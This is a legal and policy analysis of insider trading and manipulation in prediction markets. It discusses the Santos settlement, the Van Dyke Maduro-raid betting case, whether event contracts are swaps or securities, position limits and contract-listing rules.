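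On July 31 Santos settled the CFTC's first manipulation case over a prediction market. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size, and stay off all CFTC-registered venues for three years. The penalty is modest, since a trader who expects to be caught less than half the time would still profit on average, ignoring the ban and the embarrassment.

The evidence was unusually good. Timestamps on the posts and trades let the CFTC show that Santos bought No contracts shortly after telling the public he was coming. He would have been harder to charge if he had posted nothing, bought No contracts and stayed home. Akin thinks a manipulation theory could still reach people who trade on events they influence and then use that influence, but the CFTC's order also relied on the misleading posts. Because Santos settled, no court has decided whether the bets and the decision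 to stay home would have been enough.

An aide who knew about the canceled flight and bet on it would face more legal risk than Santos would if he had bet and said nothing, because the aide would be using Santos's secret and might well owe him a duty to keep it.

### The soldier and the raid

On April 23, 2026, prosecutors and the CFTC announced parallel cases against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

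The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Van Dyke allegedly did. He helped plan and carry out the raid, and on December 8, 2025 he signed an agreement never to reveal sensitive information about operations in the region. On December 24 he applied for an account at a registered exchange that listed contracts on Maduro's removal. The account did not open, although he contacted customer support on three days. On December 26 he moved about $35,000 from his bank to a cryptocurrency account he had not used all year and created an account on Polymarket's international market. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) adds that he used a virtual private network to access that market.

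He made 13 bets between December 27 and January 2, all on Yes, about whether US forces would enter or invade Venezuela, whether Maduro would lose power, and whether President Trump would invoke war powers. Most reports put his stake at $33,934. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* gives $33,034 as the stake and January 26 as the end of the betting. The date must be a slip, since the raid took place on January 3.

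At 1:15 a.m. on the day of the raid, the main Maduro contract still cost less than 13 cents. It had reached 37.5 cents when Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m., and 95.5 cents four minutes later. The Justice Department puts Van Dyke's profit at $409,881.

Prosecutors say Van Dyke withdrew most of the money the same day and sent most of his proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account. On January 6, after the trades had made the news, he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely saying he had lost access to the email address. He also changed the email address on his cryptocurrency account to one that was not in his name.

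The wallet was fairly easy to trace because the money had come from the soldier's own bank account. His application to a registered exchange had failed, but two days later he was able to trade on Polymarket's international market.

The application also helps the defense a little on Van Dyke's state of mind, which matters because Rule 180.1 covers only intentional or reckless conduct. Someone who knew that the bets were a crime would be unwise to apply first to an exchange that checks identities. Prosecutors can reply by pointing to the deleted account, the new email address and the CFTC's allegation that he had saved the results of an AI query about the secrecy of Special Forces' files.

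ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that the soldier intends to argue that people did not widely regard bets like his by military personnel as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to exclude evidence about other people's bets unless he knew of them at the time. He will also have to address Polymarket's terms, since Judge Margaret Garnett pointed out at an October hearing that every user agrees not to bet on inside information.

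Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, and opening statements were due on December 8 (Fisher 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*). The CFTC's civil case is on hold pending the criminal one (Law360, *Soldier Must Wait To Argue CFTC Case Over Maduro Trades*).

In a similar case in February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet on Israeli military operations on Polymarket. The Israeli press linked the case to an account that won around $150,000 on contracts about the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The charges included serious security offenses and bribery. Unlike most of the American charges against Van Dyke, a charge of breaching military secrecy doesn't require prosecutors to establish what kind of financial product the defendant bought.

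### When a secret counts as property

Van Dyke faces five counts. Three fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute the CFTC administers, and carry up to ten years each. Two of these, unlawful use of confidential government information and theft of nonpublic government information, apply only to trading in futures, options or swaps, despite their broader-sounding names. The fourth count is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, and the fifth is making a payment with the proceeds of a crime.

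Wire fraud is useful to prosecutors because it covers any fraudulent scheme that uses the internet or the telephone, whatever the defendant was trading. If a court decided that event contracts were outside the CFTC's authority, wire fraud might be the only charge left. But the scheme has to deprive the victim of money or property. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in a case where a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked forthcoming columns to stockbrokers. The Court reasoned that a newspaper's unpublished stories are its property. Since then, the federal appeals court in New York has found that two other kinds of secret may not be property.

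In *United States v. Blaszczak*, a consultant learned in advance what a federal health agency would pay for certain treatments and told a hedge fund, which traded on the information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court concluded that the substance and timing of an agency's decision are not government property, so officials who leak such news and people who trade on it do not commit wire fraud.

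A raid could be similar. Van Dyke allegedly used his knowledge of what the government had decided to do and when, and sold nothing that belonged to the Army. His lawyers raised this point in their motion to dismiss, and Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* identifies it as one of the main issues there.

Prosecutors can fairly answer that the agreement Van Dyke signed described the information as "the property of the Government of the United States of America." That can't settle what "property" means in a criminal statute, but it makes it harder for him to claim he had no idea the government considered the information its property. A health agency also intends to announce its decision and loses little if the news gets out a few days early, whereas the government had spent money and risked lives on a raid plan that was worthless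 if it leaked. It is hard to predict whether judges will regard those as differences in property or only in importance.

In *United States v. Chastain*, an employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, bought items he knew the site was about to feature on its home page. The appeals court threw out his wire-fraud conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury that the information must have commercial value to the company. There was evidence that OpenSea had no important commercial interest in keeping its choices secret.

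Spagnuolo's lawyers could rely heavily on this. The unreleased Google rankings are rather like OpenSea's home page, in that each is a list of what a website is about to display. Macey and Enriques's point that Google would keep compiling the rankings regardless is in effect an argument that the secret had little commercial value. Google could answer that the rankings are a publicity event, which a leak spoils. An OpenAI employee would have a weaker argument, because rival companies would pay to know a new product's launch date.

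It is unclear whether either ruling limits Rule 180.1. The rule covers deception and does not mention property, but the Supreme Court in O'Hagan treated the client's secret as the client's property. If the property requirement applied to Rule 180.1, the rule would not cover many of the secrets behind event contracts, including government decisions and the endings of reality shows whose producers didn't much care about secrecy.

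Van Dyke's lawyers also argued that wire fraud needs a victim and that their client had none. At the October hearing, one of them asked, "Who does he pay restitution to?" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The question has some force, because many of the people who sold to him might have sold anyway. But under the misappropriation theory, the victim is whoever entrusted the secret to the trader, and the traders on the other side don't have to prove anything.

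### Whether an event contract is a swap

The more general dispute is over what counts as a swap. Rule 180.1 and the special provisions on government information apply to event contracts on Polymarket's international market only if those contracts are swaps. They also cover futures traded under the rules of a registered exchange, but Polymarket's international market isn't a registered exchange.

The key part of the statutory definition of a swap requires the event to be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." Almost any event has some such consequence. A football game affects the revenue of nearby bars, and an actor's choice of dress affects a designer's sales. If such indirect effects are enough, nearly every event contract is a swap. If the connection has to be closer, courts must decide how close, and only some event contracts will qualify.

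The CFTC argues that Maduro's removal could affect the price of crude oil, Venezuelan government bonds and the country's currency. One of Van Dyke's lawyers told Judge Garnett, "This is gambling, not hedging," and argued that the event must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. The judge asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth.

The defense's slogan is a weak reading of the statute. This part of the definition doesn't mention hedging, and many people who trade oil futures are only gambling on the price of oil. The defense's demand for a direct connection is stronger, because some appeals judges have also been reluctant to read the definition so broadly.

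The federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, has adopted a narrower test. According to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026), prosecutors told Judge Garnett that the Maduro contracts would pass it because they "are inherently economic." The phrase suggests that the event itself must be economic, not merely have economic side effects. The fall of an oil-producing state's government has a reasonable claim to be such an event. Santos's travel plans do not, and it is hard to see how Google's search rankings could be one.

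Most of the other rulings come from states' attempts to treat sports contracts as illegal gambling. The appeals court that covers New Jersey stopped the state's gaming regulator from acting against Kalshi's sports contracts. Wisconsin officials sued Kalshi, Polymarket, Robinhood and others on the same day that the CFTC sued Van Dyke. The CFTC asked for an injunction to stop the Wisconsin officials, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin refused because the agency had not shown that it was likely to win. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of Novig, another exchange, are not swaps, and let New York enforce its gambling laws against the company (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

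None of these rulings binds Judge Garnett, because the Sixth Circuit's decisions don't control courts in New York and one Manhattan trial judge doesn't have to follow another. Sports contracts are also a harder case for the CFTC than contracts on the fall of a government.

The states' lawsuits conflict with the insider-trading cases. New York's attorney general sued Polymarket in September, calling it an illegal gambling operation. If a court accepts the states' view of sports contracts, Rule 180.1 does not cover them, and a team doctor who bets on an unannounced injury could be pursued only through wire-fraud charges, state gambling law or the league's own rules. *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Debevoise, warns that federal enforcement authority "hangs in the balance." The CFTC evidently agrees that much is at stake, because it obtained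 permission to oppose the dismissal of Van Dyke's criminal case.

In October 2026 the CFTC also proposed a definition of its own. A rule would help exchanges and customers plan, but it may not end the dispute, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. The CFTC can argue that its definition deserves more weight than usual, since Congress explicitly told it and the SEC in 2010 to define the term further. A new rule could not criminalize trades made before it existed, including those by Van Dyke and Spagnuolo.

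Van Dyke failed to get his case dismissed on this ground. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the swap question was left for trial. The judge will have to define "swap" for the jury. Noah Solowiejczyk, a former federal prosecutor quoted in an article on McKool Smith's website, expects the lawyers to fight over that wording because other prediction-market cases could depend on it.

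A guilty verdict would not settle the law, because juries don't give reasons and their verdicts don't bind anyone else. It would probably lead to an appeal, and the New York appeals court that decided *Blaszczak* and *Chastain* could then rule on both the swaps and property questions. An acquittal would leave both questions open, since prosecutors can't appeal it.

### Contracts that may be securities

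Some event contracts about companies may fall under the SEC rather than the CFTC because they count as security-based swaps, which the SEC regulates. That category includes contracts on an event relating to a single issuer of securities, if the event directly affects the issuer's financial statements, financial condition or financial obligations.

A merger contract seems to fit that description. A contract on Sweetgreen's profit margin or DoorDash's quarterly deliveries arguably fits too, but less clearly, because one could say that the figure only reflects the company's condition and doesn't affect it. A contract on which words a chief executive will use during an earnings call almost certainly doesn't fit, and neither does a contract on Google's rankings.

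For an employee who trades on the company's secrets, the classification matters less than one might expect, because using the employer's information is misappropriation under both Rule 10b-5 and Rule 180.1. If the contract is a security, the SEC would bring the case and could rely on decades of precedent. Directors might also become liable under the classical theory. The people they trade against need not be shareholders, but the same is true of options on a company's shares, and Congress extended insider-trading law to options in 1984 and later to security-based swaps.

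The exchanges would have a bigger problem, because ordinary members of the public can buy security-based swaps only on a registered securities exchange, and only if the swaps are registered. Kalshi's CFTC license doesn't cover such sales. If courts accepted that company contracts are security-based swaps, those contracts might have to move or close, including some with few insiders, where investigators have the best chance of finding the culprit.

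### Traders beyond American reach

Van Dyke is an American soldier who allegedly used an American bank account. A case against a foreign official betting from abroad would be far harder, because the CFTC's powers over swaps generally cover foreign activity only if it has a direct and significant connection with American commerce. That is probably why the CFTC's complaint describes Polymarket's offices in such detail. The CFTC alleges that most of the team that writes the contracts worked in New York, and that people in the United States traded the Maduro contracts and paid through American financial institutions.

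Those facts would help prosecutors against any trader on Polymarket's international market. But if the secret belonged to a foreign ministry, they could not use the special American provisions, which protect only the US government's information. They would have to use Rule 180.1, prove a duty under foreign law or a foreign contract, and persuade the other country to hand over its own official, which a government that encouraged the bet would not do.

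An unidentified trader is out of reach in a simpler way, since a criminal case needs a defendant.

### Rules for officials, and the bills in Congress

Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act restricts trading on nonpublic government information. Lawyers call these provisions the Eddie Murphy rule, after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which two commodity brokers try to profit from a stolen government crop report. Congress enacted these provisions in 2010 and expanded them in 2012. They prohibit federal employees, members of Congress, congressional staff, judges and court employees from using nonpublic information from their positions to trade futures, options or swaps. People in these positions also may not pass the information to others to help them trade, and the recipients may not knowingly use it. The provisions also prohibit anyone from stealing or misappropriating government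 information and trading on it.

Neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had charged insider trading under these provisions before Van Dyke's case. One advantage over Rule 180.1 for prosecutors is that they don't have to show who was deceived. An official breaks the law by using a secret from work to trade a swap. At the October hearing, Judge Garnett described the misuse of official information as the core of the crime and said, "The swap is just part of it." Prosecutors must still prove that the trade involved a swap.

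Congress could remove that obstacle by writing a rule that explicitly covers event contracts. By April 2026, members had introduced several bills to do this, but none had become law. The Congressional Research Service describes five that deal directly with who may trade and on what information.

| Bill | Who it would cover | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7004 | Elected federal officials, congressional staff, political appointees, executive-agency employees | Trading contracts on government policy, government action or politics while holding relevant inside information, or when they could reasonably obtain it through work |
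| H.R. 8076 (PREDICT Act) | The president, vice president, members of Congress and their spouses and dependent children, congressional staff, appointees, senior civil servants, some high-ranking officers, judges and court staff | Trading contracts tied to specific political events |
| S. 4017 | The president, vice president and members of Congress; senior executive-branch officials | All event contracts for the first group; for senior officials, contracts on matters they work on personally and substantially |
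| S. 4060 | Anyone | Trading on inside information, trading with a conflict of interest, or fixing outcomes |
| S. 4188 | The president, vice president, members of Congress, congressional staff, appointees, agency employees | Using inside information from their positions to profit from prediction-market contracts |

S. 4188 would change the law least, because section 4c(a) already forbids much the same conduct. Its main value is its reference to prediction-market contracts. Depending on how the final text defined those contracts, prosecutors might not have to argue over whether they are swaps. S. 4060 would change the law most. Its general ban on trading with inside information would go beyond the duty-based rule that the Supreme Court developed for shares, and it could catch the passenger on the train.

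The bills that ban officials from trading certain contracts altogether would be much easier to enforce. Under S. 4017, an investigator would only have to show that a senator had bought an event contract, whatever the senator knew. Exchanges could check customers against a list of banned officials. But the bans would also stop some officials with no inside information from making harmless bets.

These lists mostly name senior people. The PREDICT Act would cover certain high-ranking members of the military, so it would probably leave out a master sergeant. H.R. 7004 would reach further down, to employees of executive agencies, including those who only might have obtained the information. Many soldiers, analysts and clerks know when a raid will happen, and most of them are junior, so a ban that covered them all would have to cover a large part of the federal workforce.

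## Position limits and contract bans: what rules set before trading can prevent

To punish an insider or a manipulator, the authorities have to prove what that person knew or did. Rules set before trading starts largely avoid this problem. An exchange can cap how many contracts each trader holds, refuse to list a contract, or bar certain people from trading it, and it needs no evidence that anyone meant to cheat. However, these rules also stop honest trades.

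### Caps on futures, shares and event contracts

Position limits come from futures markets, where their main purpose is to prevent corners. In 1955 two traders, Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel, bought nearly all the onions in Chicago, along with onion futures. They then sold futures short and released their onions onto the market. By March 1956, the price of a 50-pound bag had fallen to ten cents, from $2.75 the previous August. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, which is why onions are among the few commodities outside the CFTC's authority.

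A position limit addresses the same danger without closing the market. Federal rules cap speculators' holdings in about two dozen physical commodities, including wheat and crude oil. The tightest cap applies as delivery approaches and is generally no more than a quarter of the supply that sellers could deliver. If sellers could deliver enough wheat for 8,000 contracts, a speculator could hold at most 2,000, so sellers could still find wheat elsewhere. Businesses that use futures to hedge can get exemptions.

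This reason for a cap hardly applies to event contracts, because nobody can corner them. A cap is still useful there because it limits how much one person can win by knowing the outcome in advance or fixing it.

The stock market relies on disclosure and doesn't cap how many shares a person may own, since buying a whole company is legal. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company and may want to influence it must announce this within five business days. Directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% must report their trades, usually within two business days. Exchanges do cap options positions, typically at 25,000 to 250,000 contracts on one side of the market, each covering 100 shares. Options let someone profit heavily from a small move in the share price, so a trader with enough of them has an incentive to manipulate that price. Event contracts that settle on another market's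 price create the same incentive.

The Commodity Exchange Act requires registered exchanges to adopt position limits or position accountability for speculators where necessary and appropriate. Under position accountability, a trader who passes a set level must explain the position if the exchange asks and stop adding to it if told to. In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how the Act's principles for exchanges should apply to prediction markets.

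The federal position limits for wheat and oil don't cover event contracts, so Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange set their own limits for each contract. Many of Kalshi's contracts have had a limit of $25,000 per customer for each possible outcome, but it set much higher limits for its 2024 presidential contracts.

The strictest well-known cap was on PredictIt, a political market that Victoria University of Wellington ran with the permission of CFTC staff. From 2014, a trader could put at most $850 into one contract, and each contract could have at most 5,000 traders. In 2025 the staff raised the dollar limit to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders.

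### The Maduro trades under a cap

Macey and Enriques, using Mitts and Ofir's figures, put the profit on the contract on Maduro's removal by January 31 at about $485,000. A stake of $38,533 bought about 524,000 contracts at an average of 7.4 cents, and each paid $1. The profit is more than the $409,881 that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke, and may include gains from other people's wallets.

If one trader made all these purchases and the exchange had capped positions at 25,000 contracts, the trader would have spent $1,850, collected $25,000 and made $23,150, about 95% less than without the cap. The traders on the other side would have lost that much less too.

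The result depends on whether the exchange counts contracts or dollars staked:

| Cap | Most the trader could stake | Contracts at 7.4 cents | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $38,533 (actual stake) | About 524,000 | About $485,000 |
| $25,000 staked | $25,000 | About 338,000 | About $313,000 |
| 25,000 contracts | $1,850 | 25,000 | $23,150 |
| $850 staked, as on PredictIt | $850 | About 11,500 | About $10,600 |

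A cap on dollars staked is weakest against someone who buys at long odds, as insiders with surprising news do. A cap on contracts limits the payout directly, so it is better for making cheating less rewarding.

A cap of 25,000 contracts would restrict few ordinary customers. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that sports contracts had about $6 billion of volume across 1.55 million customer accounts in December 2025. If the agency counted each contract at its full $1 value, as exchanges do, the average account traded about 3,900 contracts across all games that month. The typical customer probably traded far fewer, because professionals raise the average.

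But a soldier willing to risk prison for $400,000 might also take that risk for $23,000. Santos gave up about $17,500 in profits, and the candidates Kalshi fined traded tiny amounts.

### Where caps fail

The Maduro purchases could have stayed within the 25,000-contract limit if they had been split across 21 accounts. On an on-chain venue, where new wallets are free, this would take a few minutes. Registered exchanges can treat all accounts that one person owns or controls as a single position, and the CFTC's new identity files should make such accounts easier to find. The files will be less effective against a trader who asks 20 relatives to open accounts, though any of the relatives might reveal the scheme.

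A trader can also get around a cap without false accounts by betting on several related contracts. Van Dyke allegedly bet on an invasion and on war powers as well as on Maduro's fall, and he could have used the same secret to profit from contracts with several deadlines. If each contract has its own limit, a trader can reach all of them, then do the same on another exchange. The CFTC could set one federal limit across exchanges for closely related contracts, as it does for some futures, but someone would have to decide which event contracts are related.

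The size of the stake also matters little when the harm comes from the leak itself. If a few thousand dollars of overnight buying raises the price of a contract on a raid, a foreign intelligence service may correctly infer that the raid is coming. A position limit makes the price rise smaller, but it may still be noticeable in a thin market.

Caps of this size are also too high for small events. At 20 cents a contract, a gambler who has bribed a pitcher could buy 25,000 contracts for $5,000 and make $20,000, four times what Ortiz allegedly received for one pitch. The sportsbooks' new $200 cap on individual pitches is a better fit, because it would limit the profit at the same odds to $800, and the gambler would need seven accounts to recover the bribe. The larger cap would also have done little to prevent manipulation of the five-minute Bitcoin contracts. One trader with 25,000 contracts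 at even odds could make $12,500, while the wallets that researchers suspected of manipulation together made an average of about $5,000 in each manipulated window.

Caps also limit the people who correct false prices. On PredictIt, the prices of all the candidates in a race often added up to well over a dollar, so some of them were too high. Suppose a hopeless candidate traded at five cents. A skeptic who put in the $850 maximum could buy 894 No contracts at 95 cents and, if the candidate lost, make about $45 before fees after waiting months. Few people would bother for that return, so prices like this stayed too high.

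A cap makes it harder for one rich supporter to distort an election price. In the simulations by Smart and colleagues, the distortion was proportional to the supporter's share of the money, which a cap shrinks. But a cap also shrinks the share held by the best-informed traders. Theo could commission private polls because a correct forecast was worth tens of millions of dollars. Limited to 25,000 contracts at 60 cents, he would have made $10,000, which might not have paid for one poll. A campaign can also recruit hundreds of supporters who will each overpay up to the limit, while traders on the other side will only take part if they expect a profit.

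Position limits therefore suit contracts where research adds little and one person could profit from cheating, such as a contract on a song's place in the charts. They do more harm in a presidential market, where good forecasts are valuable and a trader would need a lot of money to distort the price for long.

### Which contracts an exchange may list

The Commodity Exchange Act has two tests that can keep an event contract off a registered exchange. The first applies to every derivative, which must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation." The second, which lawyers call the Special Rule, lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The 90-day reviews of these contracts come from the Special Rule. The agency can add similar activities to the list only by making a new rule.

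Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the tests are cumulative, so a contract that passes the public-interest test can still fail the manipulation test.

According to the Congressional Research Service, when exchanges still needed advance approval, they had to show that a new contract was not against the public interest. Now the CFTC has to object to stop a contract. *Novig, ProphetX Told to Pause Scorigami, Micro Contract Plans* (Horney, 2026) reports that in October 2026, before trading began, the agency told two sports exchanges not to list contracts they had already self-certified. It told Novig that its "micro" contracts, such as one on who would score first in a basketball game, were susceptible to manipulation.

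The CFTC had a different objection to ProphetX's "scorigami" contracts, telling the company that they were not swaps. The contracts would have paid if a game ended with a final score never seen before in that sport, a result nobody could easily fix. ProphetX says the agency only asked it to delay the contracts, and that it agreed. Horney adds that senior officials warned DraftKings and FanDuel that they risked similar action over micro contracts. Other exchanges complained that many state regulators allow sportsbooks to take the same bets.

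The CFTC has had difficulty applying the Special Rule, which dates from 2010. In 2023 the agency prohibited Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the court did not decide whether they were contrary to the public interest, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025 after the change of president. In 2024 the agency also proposed automatically banning whole categories of event contracts. It withdrew that plan in February 2026, proposed the current approach in June, and approved the final rule on December 4.

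Under the final rule, the commission first decides whether a contract involves one of the listed activities, and then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. Gayed explains that the rule defines "involve" narrowly. A contract involves war, for example, only if something that happens in a war determines how it settles. A contract on whether US forces would invade Venezuela plainly qualifies. A contract on whether Maduro would lose power may not, because it would also pay if he resigned or lost an election, even though a trader could use the same secret information to profit from both contracts.

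Under the deadlines CoinLab reports, if an exchange listed a contract on September 1, the CFTC would have until September 11 to open a review and until December 10 to finish it. A contract on a baseball game would have settled long before then, so the review is useful mainly for banning future contracts of the same type.

The ten-day deadline could be hard to meet. Macey and Enriques cite CFTC figures showing that exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026, or over 2,500 every ten days. Many are variations on one template, and Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that the June proposal would let the commission combine reviews. The proposal also required written findings and treated a review as concluded if the commission issued no order against the contract, so a busy or reluctant commission would let a contract through by doing nothing.

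### Whole games and single pitches

Under the CFTC's June proposal, the commission would consider whether a contract's prices could help anyone make an economic decision, whether its terms were clear, and whether its settlement data were reliable. It would also consider whether the contract would tempt people to leak or steal secrets and whether the exchange could supervise it properly.

One factor is who could know the answer. The proposal's examples are where a military attack will take place and which calls a referee will make. Only the soldiers and the referee have real insight, and their duties forbid them to trade. If they obey the law, the price contains almost no information, so an informative price probably means that somebody broke it. This is a good reason to do without such contracts, however often people cheat.

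Contracts on terrorism, assassination or war are "highly likely" to fail the test. Besides the risk of someone profiting from an attack, the proposal describes how a person planning one could buy No contracts to make it look unlikely and draw the authorities' attention elsewhere. For crime, the agency distinguishes contracts on individual offenses from contracts on statistics. A contract on a city's crime rate over a long period could help an insurer, and nobody would commit enough burglaries to change the result.

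The CFTC would also count it in a contract's favor if a ban would push trading to less supervised foreign markets. This is a real concern. The alleged Maduro bettor failed to open an account at a registered exchange and then bet on Polymarket's international market, where American listing rules would not have stopped the bets. But the argument gets stronger as demand rises, so it could favor contracts because people are eager to bet on them offshore.

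For sport, the proposal distinguishes results that build up over a game from single acts. Contracts on final scores, winners, and a player's or team's statistics would usually pass. The CFTC reasons that many people contribute to a whole game, so no one person can decide the result, and a player who tried would perform noticeably out of character. Contracts on one pitch, one shot or one foul would probably fail, because a single player or coach can decide the outcome. The agency would also probably prohibit contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights between players and school sports. The final rule keeps the distinction between broad results and individual acts.

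The agency is probably too optimistic about some whole-game contracts. It says that a tennis player's attempt to distort a match would typically be detectable, but Macey and Enriques point out that a player can make money by throwing a singles match. In 2023 a Belgian court convicted the head of a network that had operated for years and had worked with more than 180 tennis players to fix matches or parts of them.

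Individual statistics are also easier to rig than the proposal suggests. Jontay Porter, a basketball player with the Toronto Raptors, left two games early in 2024, claiming to be hurt or ill, so that bets on low totals would win. One bettor put $80,000 on the second game to win $1.1 million, and the sportsbook became suspicious and refused to pay. That supports the CFTC's point that surveillance can catch such schemes, but a smaller bet might have gone unnoticed.

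Sportsbooks responded by no longer offering bets on low totals for players on the NBA's most junior contracts. An event exchange can't copy this solution because every Yes contract on whether a player will score more than ten points comes with a No, which is a bet on a low total. To prevent those bets, the exchange would have to drop the contract altogether.

### Insurance on a stranger's life

Macey and Enriques would go further than the CFTC and base the listing decision on a rule from insurance law. In eighteenth-century London, people could buy life insurance on public figures they had never met. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 made such policies void unless the buyer had an interest in the insured person's life. Unlike a wife insuring her husband, a stranger had no loss to cover and would gain from the death.

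The professors emphasize that the law voids the contract without waiting for a murder. They note that fire insurance is limited on the same logic, because someone who could collect twice the value of a house would have a motive to burn it down. They would presume against listing contracts that depend on an act a trader can perform, an official's discretionary call, one person's statement or decision, or a source that someone can corrupt. They would also exclude contracts on events that would do grave harm and are hardly worth forecasting.

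An exchange could overcome the presumption by showing that position limits, independent verification or a ban on certain traders removed the danger, that the stakes were trivial, or that businesses needed the contract for hedging. The hedging exception covers contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, even though only twelve people vote on them. Macey and Enriques would also allow contracts on reality-show winners, because few people could rig the result and investigators would soon find them.

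Insurance law is a loose analogy because almost nobody who buys an event contract has an insurable interest in the event. Taken literally, the 1774 rule requiring one would abolish the market. The professors use only the part of the rule that concerns temptation. That part is sound, but applying it to event contracts requires judging how much influence is too much, which insurers do not have to do.

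The CFTC's public-interest test and the professors' presumption lead to different results:

| Contract | CFTC's June factors | Macey and Enriques |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a team game | Unlikely to fail | List |
| The next pitch, or a referee's call | Likely to fail | Presume against listing |
| Place of a military attack | Highly likely to fail | Do not list |
| Whether an official resigns by a date | Outside the test | Presume against listing |
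| Whether a flight is canceled or a power grid fails | Outside the test | Presume against listing |
| The Fed's next rate decision | Outside the test | List |

The contracts outside the test involve none of the activities that Congress named. To stop a contract on a flight cancellation, the CFTC would have to show that the contract was readily susceptible to manipulation, or write a new rule. Its letter to Novig suggests it is willing to use the manipulation standard. That standard fits these cases better, since an airline employee's ability to cancel a flight has nothing to do with war or gaming.

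The professors' distinction is hard to apply to politics. They object to a contract on whether an official will resign but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran, and they admit that the settlement of Kalshi's contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as supreme leader was "extremely problematic." When a ruler holds office for life, a contract on the ruler's departure is close to a bet on the ruler's death.

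### Punishing manipulation afterward

The business-law professors Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh prefer punishment to exclusion. According to Macey and Enriques, the three professors' proposal would make outcome manipulation an offense in itself and rely on aggressive enforcement after the fact. Both pairs of proposals would not restrict lawful informed trading, and Turk and his colleagues would encourage it.

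An automatic offense would make some cases much simpler. The CFTC relied on Santos's misleading posts, but with an automatic offense it might need to show only that he bet on staying away and then stayed away. Enforcement also deals with schemes that nobody foresaw. For example, an exchange listing a market on the Spotify chart could easily have failed to consider how much 500,000 fake streams would cost. A ban also removes a contract for everyone, including thousands of people who enjoy betting on it and couldn't rig it.

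Catching people is difficult. In the earlier example, a pitcher's friend made $40,000 from one ball. If the authorities had a 10% chance of catching the friend and taking back the profit, they would also need to impose a fine of more than $360,000 for the scheme to lose money on average. Prison and a lifetime ban from baseball are heavier penalties than that, but Emmanuel Clase was earning millions of dollars a year when prosecutors say he threw pitches for bribes. If the allegations are true, the threat of losing that income did not deter him.

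Punishment afterward also comes too late for some victims, and it could not have spared Fabian the death threats. Refusing to list a contract is clearly better when an offense leaves little evidence and the forecast is nearly worthless, as with a bet on a single pitch. Enforcement is more suitable for contracts that people have good reasons to trade and that are expensive to rig.

### Keeping some people out

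An exchange that doesn't want to drop a contract can bar the people who could exploit it. Kalshi's ban on traders with influence over an event let it punish the two political candidates without showing fraud. The ban is part of Kalshi's agreement with its customers, so Kalshi can fine or suspend those who break it and keep them from trading again, but it has no power over anyone who isn't a customer.

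Trading bans are easiest to enforce when the exchange can get a list of the people they cover. Candidates file papers to run for office, and leagues know their players, coaches and referees. The CFTC's June proposal would count it in a contract's favor if the exchange shared information with the sport's governing body, reported suspicious trades to it, and consulted it about new contracts. Law360's *NBA Strikes Prediction Market Deals With CFTC, Platforms* reports that the NBA has made agreements with Kalshi, Polymarket and the CFTC. An exchange can then compare its customers' names with the league's lists before any of them trades. An employee ban is harder to enforce because the exchange depends on what customers enter about their jobs.

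A list of banned players does not include their friends. In the baseball case, the alleged bettors were gamblers outside the sport, so a ban on players would not have blocked their bets. Kalshi could also prohibit relatives and associates and fine those it found, but it has no list of them to check in advance. Congressional candidates' spouses are easier to identify than a pitcher's acquaintances.

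The CFTC's proposal treats bans on traders as a safeguard that helps a contract pass. But if an exchange has to bar everyone who knows anything about the event, the public can't learn much from the price, and the agency counts that against the contract. Millions of fans have informed opinions about who will win a game even if the players can't trade, whereas a market on a secret raid that excludes officials is left with only guesswork and leaks.

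### Why the stock market cannot do the same

Securities law has some rules of this type. Directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% of a listed company may not sell its shares short, and the company can claim any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months. Neither rule requires proof of what anyone knew. Both work because the law defines a short list of people who must report their trades.

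The stock market can't exclude the people who influence a company's value. Chief executives affect the share price every working day, and shareholders often want them to own stock so that they gain when the company does well. There is no similar reason for a pitcher to own contracts on the next pitch.

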